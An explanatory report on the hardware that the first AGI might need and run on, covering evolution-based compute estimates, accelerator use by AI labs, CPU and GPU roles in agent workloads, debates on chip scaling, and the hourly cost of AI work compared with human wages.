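The most computationally demanding environment anyone has seriously considered is the history of life. Evolution produced human intelligence, so in principle a big enough computer could do the same by simulating evolution, even if nobody understood how intelligence works. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power required in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), assuming 10²⁵ neurons, a billion years of evolution and a one-year limit on the simulation's running time. This is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed, which takes 10³⁷ FLOP/s at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, mainly because models of a neuron differ so much in detail.

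Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. She assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, most of them tiny, with nervous systems that each do about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take a billion H100s at full speed about three billion years. Cotra gave this scenario 10% of the weight in her forecast, and the estimate is mostly useful as a very high upper limit on the computation training could require.

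The estimate may not even be an upper limit, because both calculations count only the nervous systems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that Cotra's figure leaves out the computation needed for the environment. Isaac Gym's results give a rough idea of how much that could be. One A100, rated at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, simulated 700,000 steps per second of the four-legged Ant. At 60 steps per simulated second, it could run almost 12,000 Ants in real time, so each one used about 1.7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s of the chip's capacity. That is more than 100,000 times what Cotra allows for an average animal's nervous system, and adding it for every animal would raise her total from 10⁴¹ to over 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Simulating the body actually takes less computation than this, because part of the GPU's time went on learning and physics code never reaches a chip's rated speed. But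 the Ant's world is just a flat floor, and adding food, weather or other animals would take more.

For larger brains, simulating the brain takes more computation than simulating the body. By the same calculation, a simulated humanoid body takes about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain is 10¹⁵, over 100,000 times as much. The environment would take most of the computation only if a developer repeated the long early stages of evolution, with vast numbers of creatures that have very small brains. Shulman and Bostrom expected that designers could skip much of this by selecting for intelligence directly, though they couldn't say how much computation it would save. The argument doesn't require realistic physics, so a developer could also choose a simpler environment, such as a board game, which advances in nanoseconds.

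## Observation: what deployed AI systems run on

Every leading AI product runs its models on accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The five largest designers of these chips had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity, and Google's TPUs came second.

The leading developers use different accelerators, however. The table is based mainly on two sets of estimates from Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both give each developer's chips as the number of H100s with the same rated speed.

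| Developer | Main chips | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's TPUs | perhaps just under 2 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | over 1 million |
| xAI | Nvidia GPUs | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | mostly GPUs | probably fewer than OpenAI |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI divided this by the power an Nvidia server draws. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave almost the same result. The Anthropic estimate relies partly on a memo in which OpenAI guessed at Anthropic's capacity. All the estimates count only AI chips, so they would miss a model that a developer ran on CPUs.

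Developers are using more kinds of accelerator in 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the previous quarter. *AI Chip Architectures* (Peake) notes that Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips, and that Cerebras now serves some of OpenAI's users. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators. Anthropic has also rented one whole data centre and part of another from xAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

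A leading model doesn't need Nvidia's chips, or even GPUs. Claude runs on three families of accelerator with quite different designs. But none of these companies has chosen CPUs as the main processors for its models. All of them could buy as many CPUs as they liked, while most complain that they can't get enough accelerators. At the earlier estimate of about 13 server CPUs to one H100, replacing OpenAI's chips would take 23 million CPUs drawing nearly 12 gigawatts, six times the power OpenAI had.

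The United States has restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and they responded by finding other accelerators. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of that year, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

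This is evidence about what companies prefer when they build very large models for very many users. It can't rule out a different kind of AI that would run well on CPUs, because nobody has deployed one at this level.

### Why one model needs many accelerators

An accelerator's memory is fast but limited, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the investment firm Wing VC, puts the total with overhead at about 1,053 gigabytes. The usual server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the operator has to compress the model or spread it over two servers. Eight of AMD's MI300X chips have 1,536 gigabytes, enough to hold the model with about 480 to spare.

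The spare memory holds each conversation's store of intermediate results. In Llama 3.1 405B this store grows by about half a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes. The AMD server could hold about nine of those at once, or about 90 conversations of 10,000 tokens. Holding more conversations at once allows bigger batches. In a late 2024 test that Wing VC cites, the AMD server produced about 1,970 tokens per second and the H100 server 643, even though AMD's software was less mature.

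Splitting a model across chips also speeds up reading its weights from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s. Together the chips read 60 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 27 milliseconds.

The 27-millisecond figure is based on the chips working as one machine, which requires fast links. When chips share each matrix multiplication, a model with 120 layers and two exchanges per layer has to wait for the links 240 times for every token. If each wait lasts about 4.5 microseconds, the communication delay used earlier to calculate the latency wall, the waits total about 1 millisecond. On a slower network that took 100 microseconds per exchange, they would add 24 milliseconds and nearly double the time per token.

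The Intel server that Venieri and colleagues tested could hold the same model, but it would need almost four seconds to read 1.6 terabytes once. CPUs usually lack fast memory. Three companies make most of the stacked high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators, and Epoch AI calls this memory perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

Memory and links matter enough that Epoch AI now judges chips for inference with an index that counts them as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

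CPU memory is used as overflow space for GPUs. While an agent waits for a tool to finish, its intermediate results sit unused in the GPU's expensive memory. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) describes MORI, a system that ranks agents by the share of recent time they spent waiting. It keeps the busiest agents' data on the GPU, moves the next group's to CPU memory and discards the rest. With the same total memory for this data, MORI handled 24% more work than the best competing system, even with 60% of the GPU's portion moved to the CPU.

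### What CPUs do for an agent

Deployed agents split their work between CPUs and GPUs much as agents in training do. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which CPUs handle routing, retrieval, tools and checks, and GPUs run the model.

It is easy to misread where such an agent "runs", because its control program and the model that makes its decisions can be on different machines. In one experiment in *Nexus* (2026), researchers moved an agent's whole control program to OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers, and limited it to one CPU and 512 megabytes of memory. The agent read a file, computed a checksum, opened the settings on an Android device and wrote its results to another file. Although this agent could fairly be said to run on a tiny CPU, it got its decisions from an 8-billion-parameter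 model on another machine, which it called twice in each run.

The most detailed measurements of the CPU's role come from Georgia Tech and Intel. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an RTX Pro 6000 workstation GPU. The other had a 72-core ARM-based Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. The table gives the share of response time spent on tools.

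| Agent's task | Main tool | Intel and RTX Pro 6000 | Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Search of a 115-gigabyte collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculating 3D shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming | Running code | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

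The figures for mathematics are what remains after subtracting the model's share. With medium-sized molecules, the model took more than half the time on both machines.

The jump in programming could come from the second machine's faster GPU, without its CPU having more to do. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, 38 for running code and 62 for the model. A GPU three times as fast cuts the model's part to about 21 seconds. The code still takes 38 seconds, which is now 65% of the total. This is Amdahl's law again, with the CPU taking a larger share of the remaining time as accelerators get faster. The two machines also had different CPUs, so some of the change may come from Grace running the code more slowly.

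The highest percentages probably overstate how much CPUs matter to a leading system. Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which answer quickly. If a tool takes 85% of the total time, switching to a bigger model that takes ten times as long would cut the tool's share to 36%. The choice of tools also raised the CPU's share. The document search compared each question with every entry, but many systems use an index to find good matches without checking them all. The web agent summarised pages with an older program that runs on a CPU instead of a language model. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

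Many agent tools are themselves neural networks, and these can run better on GPUs than on CPUs. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) reports tests of 19 AI tools that agents might call, of which 11 ran better on a GPU and one ran better on a CPU. For the other seven, the choice made little difference or depended on circumstances.

### One agent, many agents

An agent working alone needs very little CPU power. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, tested this at Brown University with 39 command-line tasks on an Intel desktop processor. They recorded a model's responses once and replayed them in every test so the agent always gave the same commands. They then subtracted the time they had allowed for the model.

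Increasing the number of cores from one to eight cut the median task's CPU-side work from 11.1 seconds to 10.7. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz helped more, but only cut the median from 12.1 seconds to 10.3. Doubling the memory speed changed it by about 1%. Extra cores helped little because most commands had to run one after another, and Adiletta and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining delay comes from the small caches inside each core. They tested only one set of tasks and one small model, and a task that compiles a large program would surely use more cores.

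CPUs become a bottleneck when many agents share them. In the same study, the median task took 13.4 seconds with eight agents running at once, about 20% longer than with one agent on one core, even though each of the eight had its own core. When Raj and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the average time to summarise web pages doubled, while the model's time hardly changed. They conclude that CPUs are fundamentally less efficient than GPUs at parallel work, but their machines had 64 and 72 cores, so at 128 requests most cores were handling two each.

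Better scheduling removed part of this problem without new hardware. When the CPU handled everything at once, the GPU spent much of its time waiting for input. The researchers let only 64 CPU-heavy requests run at once and made the others wait. Under heavy load, the system then completed 1.7 times as many requests.

How much CPU an agent needs also varies with the task. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a question-answering agent ran up to 13 times faster with eight cores instead of two, but that software-repair agents depended much less on the CPU. In ordinary chatbots the slowest part is always the GPU, but *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that in agent systems it changes with the request, the model, the tools and the hardware.

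Data from a commercial cloud is consistent with this. Researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin studied records of real requests and ran their own agents. Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026) reports that one job led to 580 calls to the model and 552 to tools, so the work passed between GPU and CPU hundreds of times. The CPUs did little for long periods, then had sudden bursts of work. Some GPUs were overloaded while others were idle.

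In the same article, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that tools took at least as long as the model in just over 27% of requests. If that is typical, the model is usually the slower part, and the 88% that Raj and colleagues measured in chemistry is unusual. The Azure team also built Agora, a system that lends idle CPU cores to other programs and puts more agents on each GPU. It freed about a third of the GPUs. An operator whose machines are poorly used may gain more from software like this than from buying CPUs.

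### How many CPUs for each GPU

Even so, agents have made server CPUs sought after again. ServeTheHome's *Building a Dense Agentic AI CPU Rack Today* describes them as having gone from out of favour to "ultra-important" and calls agents a net addition to demand. These CPUs work beside accelerators, running the agents' browsers and code, and companies that buy them still need hardware to run the model.

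The number of CPU cores per GPU depends almost entirely on the cluster's purpose. Nvidia's GB200 system has one 72-core Grace CPU for every two GPUs, or 36 cores per GPU, which is enough to keep the GPUs supplied with work. Raj and colleagues' machines had 64 and 72 cores per GPU. OpenAI's Dota system had 500 per GPU in 2018, because the CPUs also ran the game. Adiletta and colleagues cite SwarmX, a recent scheduling system for agents, whose developers tested it on a production cluster with nearly a million cores and 1,000 GPUs, or almost 1,000 cores per GPU. These figures don't form a trend, since the clusters do different jobs, but they show how far the ratio can rise when agents' tools account for most of the work.

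GPUs still account for most of the electrical power at the one large site for which this report has a published comparison. SoftwareSeni's *How the Arm AGI CPU Architecture Serves Agentic AI Data Centre Workloads*, a post on a business blog, puts the CPU and storage building at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre for OpenAI at 48 megawatts and the GPU cluster at 295, a ratio of about one to six. The comparison is rough because the first figure includes storage and the second includes the CPUs inside the GPU servers. The post predicts that later GPUs will need relatively more CPU power, partly because of the sandboxes that developers use in training.

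ARM processors are widely used in deployed AI systems, mostly because Nvidia builds them into its own systems. Epoch AI counts 1.9 million GPUs in GB200 systems and 1.5 million in the newer GB300 systems by the end of 2025. These systems have one ARM-based Grace CPU for every two GPUs, or about 1.7 million in total. This count doesn't give ARM's share of the whole server market, where x86 processors from Intel and AMD also host accelerators and run agents' tools. Since both kinds of processor do the same jobs in working systems, the instruction set matters as little here as it did in the tests of inference.

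The companies selling these chips make larger claims. NVIDIA advertises its Vera CPU, the successor to Grace, as up to 1.5 times as fast as competing x86 chips at running agents' sandboxes. Arm estimates that racks of its new "AGI CPU" can do up to twice the work of comparable x86 racks. Both figures are sellers' upper limits. In the Brown experiments, more than doubling a CPU's clock speed shortened a typical agent's task by only about 15%, which gives some reason for caution.

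The name "AGI CPU" could also be misleading. Arm's partner Supermicro sells racks of up to 336 of these chips for "agentic AI and inference workloads", so some customers may well run smaller models on them. AMD, which makes both CPUs and GPUs, says that large language models in general run predominantly on GPUs, with a host CPU to keep the GPUs busy.

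## Expert judgement: what the first systems will run on

Tim Dettmers, whose team built the SERA coding agents, thinks AI chips have almost stopped improving. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is best known for methods of running and fine-tuning models at low precision. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 blog post, Dettmers argues that people who expect AGI forget that computing is physical. Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that runs models on GPUs for its customers, published a reply a week later. The two disagree about how much more today's kind of chip can do. Other researchers disagree about whether the first AGI will need a vast number of those chips or only one.

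### Dettmers's case that chips have peaked

A chip computes by moving data to its arithmetic units and combining it there. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but improve movement less, and Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. For example, a CPU's caches all use the same kind of memory, but the larger ones are slower because their data is further from the core.

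Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough. Even with the memory of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, such a chip would have to do about 600,000 operations with every byte it read to run at full speed, compared with about 300 for an H100. He also says that memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip. That is an exaggeration for the older TPU in John Hennessy's breakdown, where arithmetic took up 39%, but Dettmers's main point doesn't depend on it.

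He also holds that each equal improvement takes several times as many resources as the last. For years GPUs improved fast enough to offset this. In his view their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and since then manufacturers have added features that help only once, such as matrix units, stacked memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and the scaling of models to last one or perhaps two more years.

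Hennessy is less pessimistic, but he also thinks most of the easy gains from specialised chips have already been made. He doubts that scaling existing models alone will produce AGI, and expects further progress to require a combination of new algorithms, models and chip designs.

### Fu's reply

Fu argues that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his post, the training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. He also points out that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips and had yet to show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could do.

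The spare capacity Fu identifies in training is equal to only one year of growth in computation. Perfect software would make a run at 20% utilisation five times as fast, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used in leading training runs has grown fivefold every year since 2020. A more realistic improvement, to 40% utilisation, is equal to about five months of growth.

During inference, much of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle because it is waiting for data from memory, which is the problem Dettmers complains about. Software can also slow inference, as in the test described earlier, where an H100 ran at 27% of the speed its memory allowed.

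Fu hopes for gains from training in 4-bit arithmetic, the last item on Dettmers's list of one-off features. Developers have already started to use the format. SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek V4 mostly used the developer's own version, which has 4-bit weights in its experts and 8-bit weights in its attention layers.

Designing models and chips together might achieve more than changing either alone. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that a series of twofold gains in the model, the software and the silicon can multiply to a hundredfold gain. That would take almost seven doublings, and he doesn't show that so many are still available.

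### The forecast against the chips and models of 2026

Arithmetic performance per dollar has risen since 2018, contrary to the claim that performance per dollar peaked that year. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is around 200 times as fast, so it provides 37 times the performance per dollar.

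Lower precision doesn't explain this, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't count as faster. Nvidia introduced its matrix units in 2017, so some of the 37-fold gain came before 2018. The estimate also uses the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. Value for money hardly changed from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

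Dettmers is closer to the truth about memory. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the memory in an Nvidia V100, a leading chip in 2018, could deliver at most about 1,200 gigabytes per second, while that in a Rubin GPU can deliver about 16,000. Chips have therefore kept getting faster at reading from memory, but Ma and Patterson also find that the price of each gigabyte per second of stacked memory rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025.

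By contrast, the price of bandwidth for the ordinary memory that CPUs use fell by 55% between 2022 and 2025. If both trends continue, CPU servers will become better value for running a model for one user, where bandwidth sets the speed. They would still use far more electricity than processors with stacked memory, since ordinary server memory delivers about 4 gigabytes per second for each watt, compared with about 41 for the newest stacked memory. The price of all memory jumped in 2026, though Ma and Patterson expect the earlier trends to return.

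They also describe improvements that Dettmers leaves out. As of January 2026, no GPU or TPU had been designed only for running language models. One proposal is to stack flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, the way manufacturers now stack faster memory. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and deliver data at the same rate. Flash responds slowly and wears out with repeated writing, but a finished model's weights don't change. Kimi K3, at 4 bits per parameter, would fit in three of these stacks, compared with 30 of the present kind.

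NVIDIA (2026) reports that each Rubin GPU trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 in the November 2026 results of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to reach a set accuracy. A cluster of 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained the benchmark's version of DeepSeek-V3 in 4.1 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the same number of GB300s. These figures don't account for price, so they don't show whether Rubin is better value.

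The reported gains in inference are much larger. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold increase in the work agents do per watt. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports an increase of up to 30-fold over the GB300, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's own measurements of coding agents. Even the smaller figure suggests that improvements to memory, links and software across a whole rack were still producing gains in late 2026.

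Models haven't levelled off either, though Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth of its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

Dettmers's rule about resources has held up better. The index rises in a straight line while computation grows fivefold a year. Most of that growth comes from spending, since training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and cheaper computing contributes only a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost $150 billion in 2030. Cost is therefore a real limit, but probably one more than two years away. Dettmers's deadline doesn't pass until December 2027.

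### The largest cluster or one small machine

If the first AGI is a larger version of today's models, it will probably appear on one of the largest clusters, because the first developer to reach a new level pays the most for it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls quickly, but the cost of running the benchmarks has stayed flat or risen because better results have required larger models and longer reasoning. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that spending on computing and research can't grow at its current rate much beyond 2030, so developers can rely on that growth for only a few more years.

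Byrnes expects something closer to the older "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team builds the first AGI with very little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models' abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to roughly what people already know. He thinks going further would take a different learning algorithm, and that this algorithm could be trained and run on a single gaming GPU.

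A reader objected that models can also learn by trial and error on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs. The results of 2026 support this objection. When AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, it had no human solution to imitate. This weakens the main reason for thinking that language models can't learn every kind of work, though it doesn't show that they can.

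Other objections in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* concern the small team. Several newer architectures, including Mamba, have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, and one commenter concludes that most gains come from scale. Another replies that these architectures may have the same limitation because they share an overall approach. A third critic says that Paul Christiano's arguments for gradual progress apply to new methods too. Christiano expects a weaker version of any powerful technology to come first. If so, large companies would have time to notice the new method and move it onto their own clusters before it reached human level.

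Money is no longer much of an obstacle for small groups. One commenter estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. On the assumptions used earlier for a frontier run, 1,300 server CPUs could do the same amount in three months for about three times the price of using GPUs, which a university could afford. If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, and the learning could run in parallel, having to use CPUs would inconvenience its inventors but wouldn't stop them.

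Byrnes expects the inventors to use GPUs. He expects GPUs to work well enough for a new algorithm once programmers have adapted the software, though he doesn't think they would be the best possible chip for it. People already use GPUs for many AI methods that aren't deep neural networks. The new method may also be only partly new. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

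For now, the evidence favours the large clusters. The companies that own them built the leading models, and nobody has demonstrated the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. Dettmers takes a middle position. He points to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that came close to the best models of 2025 with far fewer resources. He thinks better software could let small operators run a model with about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as the largest laboratories run theirs. But he expects these operators to use existing GPUs or Huawei's accelerators, so those with smaller budgets would use fewer accelerators of the same kind.

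### The hardware lottery

Researchers might never notice an algorithm that GPUs run badly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By the 1960s researchers had worked out backpropagation, the method of calculating how to correct each weight, and by 1988 they had reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. But most of the field didn't take neural networks seriously until the 2010s. Hooker blames CPUs for much of the delay, because they had to bring data through a narrow channel from memory and couldn't train networks with many layers.

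Specialised machines existed in the 1980s, but most, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. The Connection Machine's manufacturer went bankrupt. Later chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns. General-purpose processors were also improving so fast that a new CPU could soon overtake a specialised design. GPUs avoided this problem because video game players had already paid for them.

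The hardware lottery may now work against ideas that suit CPUs. Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, were meant to recognise an object from any angle. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs, but Hooker reports that performance fell sharply on GPUs and TPUs. When she wrote, designing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and a manufacturer needed more than three years of customer demand to make it worthwhile. Few companies would take that risk for an unproven idea. Capsule networks might not have beaten rival methods even on better hardware, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

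*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests, less convincingly, that chips designed for transformers may also be holding back diffusion models that write text. Ma and Patterson find that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which is the one resource that accelerators have in excess when they run ordinary language models.

Researchers can also influence the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, to give manufacturers a reason to build it. Dettmers says that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs include the number formats his own research had found best. According to Patel, DeepSeek instead shaped the experts in its models to fit Nvidia's existing Hopper chips, and as a result the models run poorly on Google's TPUs.

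If Hooker is right, the success of GPUs is weak evidence that intelligence needs them. But it is still good evidence that the first AGI will run on them, since most of the people trying to build one test their ideas on GPUs and drop the ones that run slowly.

### Brain-like and analogue chips

Some people expect AGI to need a chip that works more like a brain. Readers commenting on Dettmers's post argued that analogue parts called memristors promise to be far more efficient than GPUs. They also argued that a brain running on 40 watts obviously isn't multiplying matrices, and probably finds memories by their content in some way that engineers don't yet understand.

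A memristor is an electrical component that keeps whatever resistance it is set to. It can therefore store a weight and multiply by it in the same place. Suppose the inputs are voltages of 2, 1 and 3, and the three memristors on one wire let through 4, 0 and 5 units of current per volt. The currents of 8, 0 and 15 add up on the wire to 23, the same answer that the CPU and TPU reached at the start. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory, so this step avoids the bottleneck that worries Dettmers. In practice the currents are noisy, and the chip has to convert them back into digital numbers, which takes energy and space.

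This is an argument for cheaper AI. It doesn't show that AGI is impossible without such chips, because a digital computer can do the same multiplication with more energy. The history of unusual chips also gives reason for caution. Hooker mentions an analogue neural-network chip from 1991 that was promising but too expensive to keep developing. Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied entirely on fast on-chip memory, but Ma and Patterson report that both companies had to add external memory when language models became too large for the on-chip memory.

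Putting digital processors inside memory chips is a less radical way to shorten the distance. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but each processor can reach only 32 to 64 megabytes, so a 35-gigabyte model would have to run in 550 to 1,100 pieces. They prefer to put the processors on a separate chip close to the memory. This gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, and the model would need only two or three pieces.

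Dettmers once took a stronger view of the brain's advantage, writing in a comment as a PhD student that the brain computes far more densely than any conventional computer ever will, because silicon that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. He thought that only quantum computers might make AGI possible, in about 2035 to 2037, and that even those might be too hard to supply with data. His argument assumes that an AGI has to match the brain's computation, which the much lower estimates by Carlsmith and Byrnes give reason to doubt.

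### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The same comment helps test Dettmers's judgement. He predicted that chips would reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that at most two more orders of magnitude in capability were realistic. Epoch AI finds that the computation in leading training runs has grown by about four orders of magnitude since 2020. This doesn't refute him outright, because computation isn't the same as capability and much of the growth came from buying more chips. But he has announced an imminent limit at least twice, and progress continued after the first.

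His claim that AGI will never happen also depends on what he means by AGI. In the earlier comment, he required that it make no "silly" mistakes. If it only had to solve problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with a colleague who thought it possible. In 2025 he required it to do physical work as well, and much of his argument was about the cost of collecting data for robots. Neither definition matches AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, so his conclusion is little evidence on whether such a system could run on today's chips.

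Dettmers and Fu are most reliable on how efficiently neural networks use chips, which is the subject they both work on. When they discussed their disagreement in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the talk of future hardware covered Nvidia, AMD, TPUs, Cerebras and inference chips, all of which are accelerators or companies that make them. Their focus on accelerators deserves more weight than either man's forecast about AGI, because it rests on daily experience with the machines. However, it applies only if the first AGI is a large neural network, and expertise in chips gives neither of them special insight into whether it will be.

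## What the evidence means for costs and deployment

If the first AGI is a large neural network that runs on accelerators, its operating cost will determine how many people can use it and how many copies can work at once. Nobody can know that cost in advance, but the models of late 2026 provide a starting point for estimating it.

### What an hour of AI work costs

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest model on public sale in early December 2026. It cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists its speed as 103 tokens per second (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). In an hour of continuous writing, the model would produce about 371,000 tokens, which would cost about $15.

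The input costs more than that. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and in Artificial Analysis's tests the model processed about 100 input tokens for every output token. That makes 38 million input tokens in the hour, or $306 at full price. However, Anthropic discounts input by 98% if its servers have kept it from an earlier step. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, recorded real coding sessions in which more than 95% of the input could be reused this way. With 95% reused, the input costs $21 and the whole hour costs $36.

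Artificial Analysis's averages of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task also work out to $36 an hour. The match is partly luck, since no agent generates text continuously.

The agent's CPU time adds little to the total cost at this price. A sandbox that reserves as much memory as Amazon's costs about three cents an hour on the earlier assumptions, and a whole two-CPU server costs 67 cents.

Open-weight models are much cheaper. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens, along with the input that goes with them, from Kimi K2.6, the best open model of May 2026. The table compares the cost of three ways to produce Fable's 371,000 tokens. The last row assumes that Kimi K3 would write about ten tokens per second on Intel's two-CPU test server, as estimated earlier, and would spend nearly three hours reading new input.

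| Model and machine | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, at Anthropic's price | 1 hour | $36 |
| Kimi K2.6, at its developer's price | 3 hours | $4.50 |
| Kimi K3 on two server CPUs, hardware and power only | 13 hours | $9 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Fable is the strongest of the three models, Epoch AI assumes less input per token written, and a company's price also has to cover research and profit. The CPU figure is also optimistic, because decoding slows as a session gets longer. Still, it suggests that running a large model on CPUs would be slow but not ruinously expensive.

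### Comparing that with a wage

Someone who earns $72,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year also costs $36 an hour, before taxes and office space. At least one large employer seems willing to pay that much for AI on top of a salary. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, or $37.50 an hour over an eight-hour day.

An hour of AI work and an hour of human work can produce very different amounts, though, so the cost of a finished task is a better comparison. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, which costs $288, and Fable attempts it for $26.54. If half the attempts fail and somebody on the same wage spends an hour checking each attempt, every success costs $125. If checking takes more than about three and a quarter hours per attempt, it's cheaper to have the person do the task.

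Current models' failure rate on real jobs therefore matters more than their price per token. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An AGI would meet that standard by definition. If it cost $36 an hour, it would undercut most professionals on any task it did faster than them.

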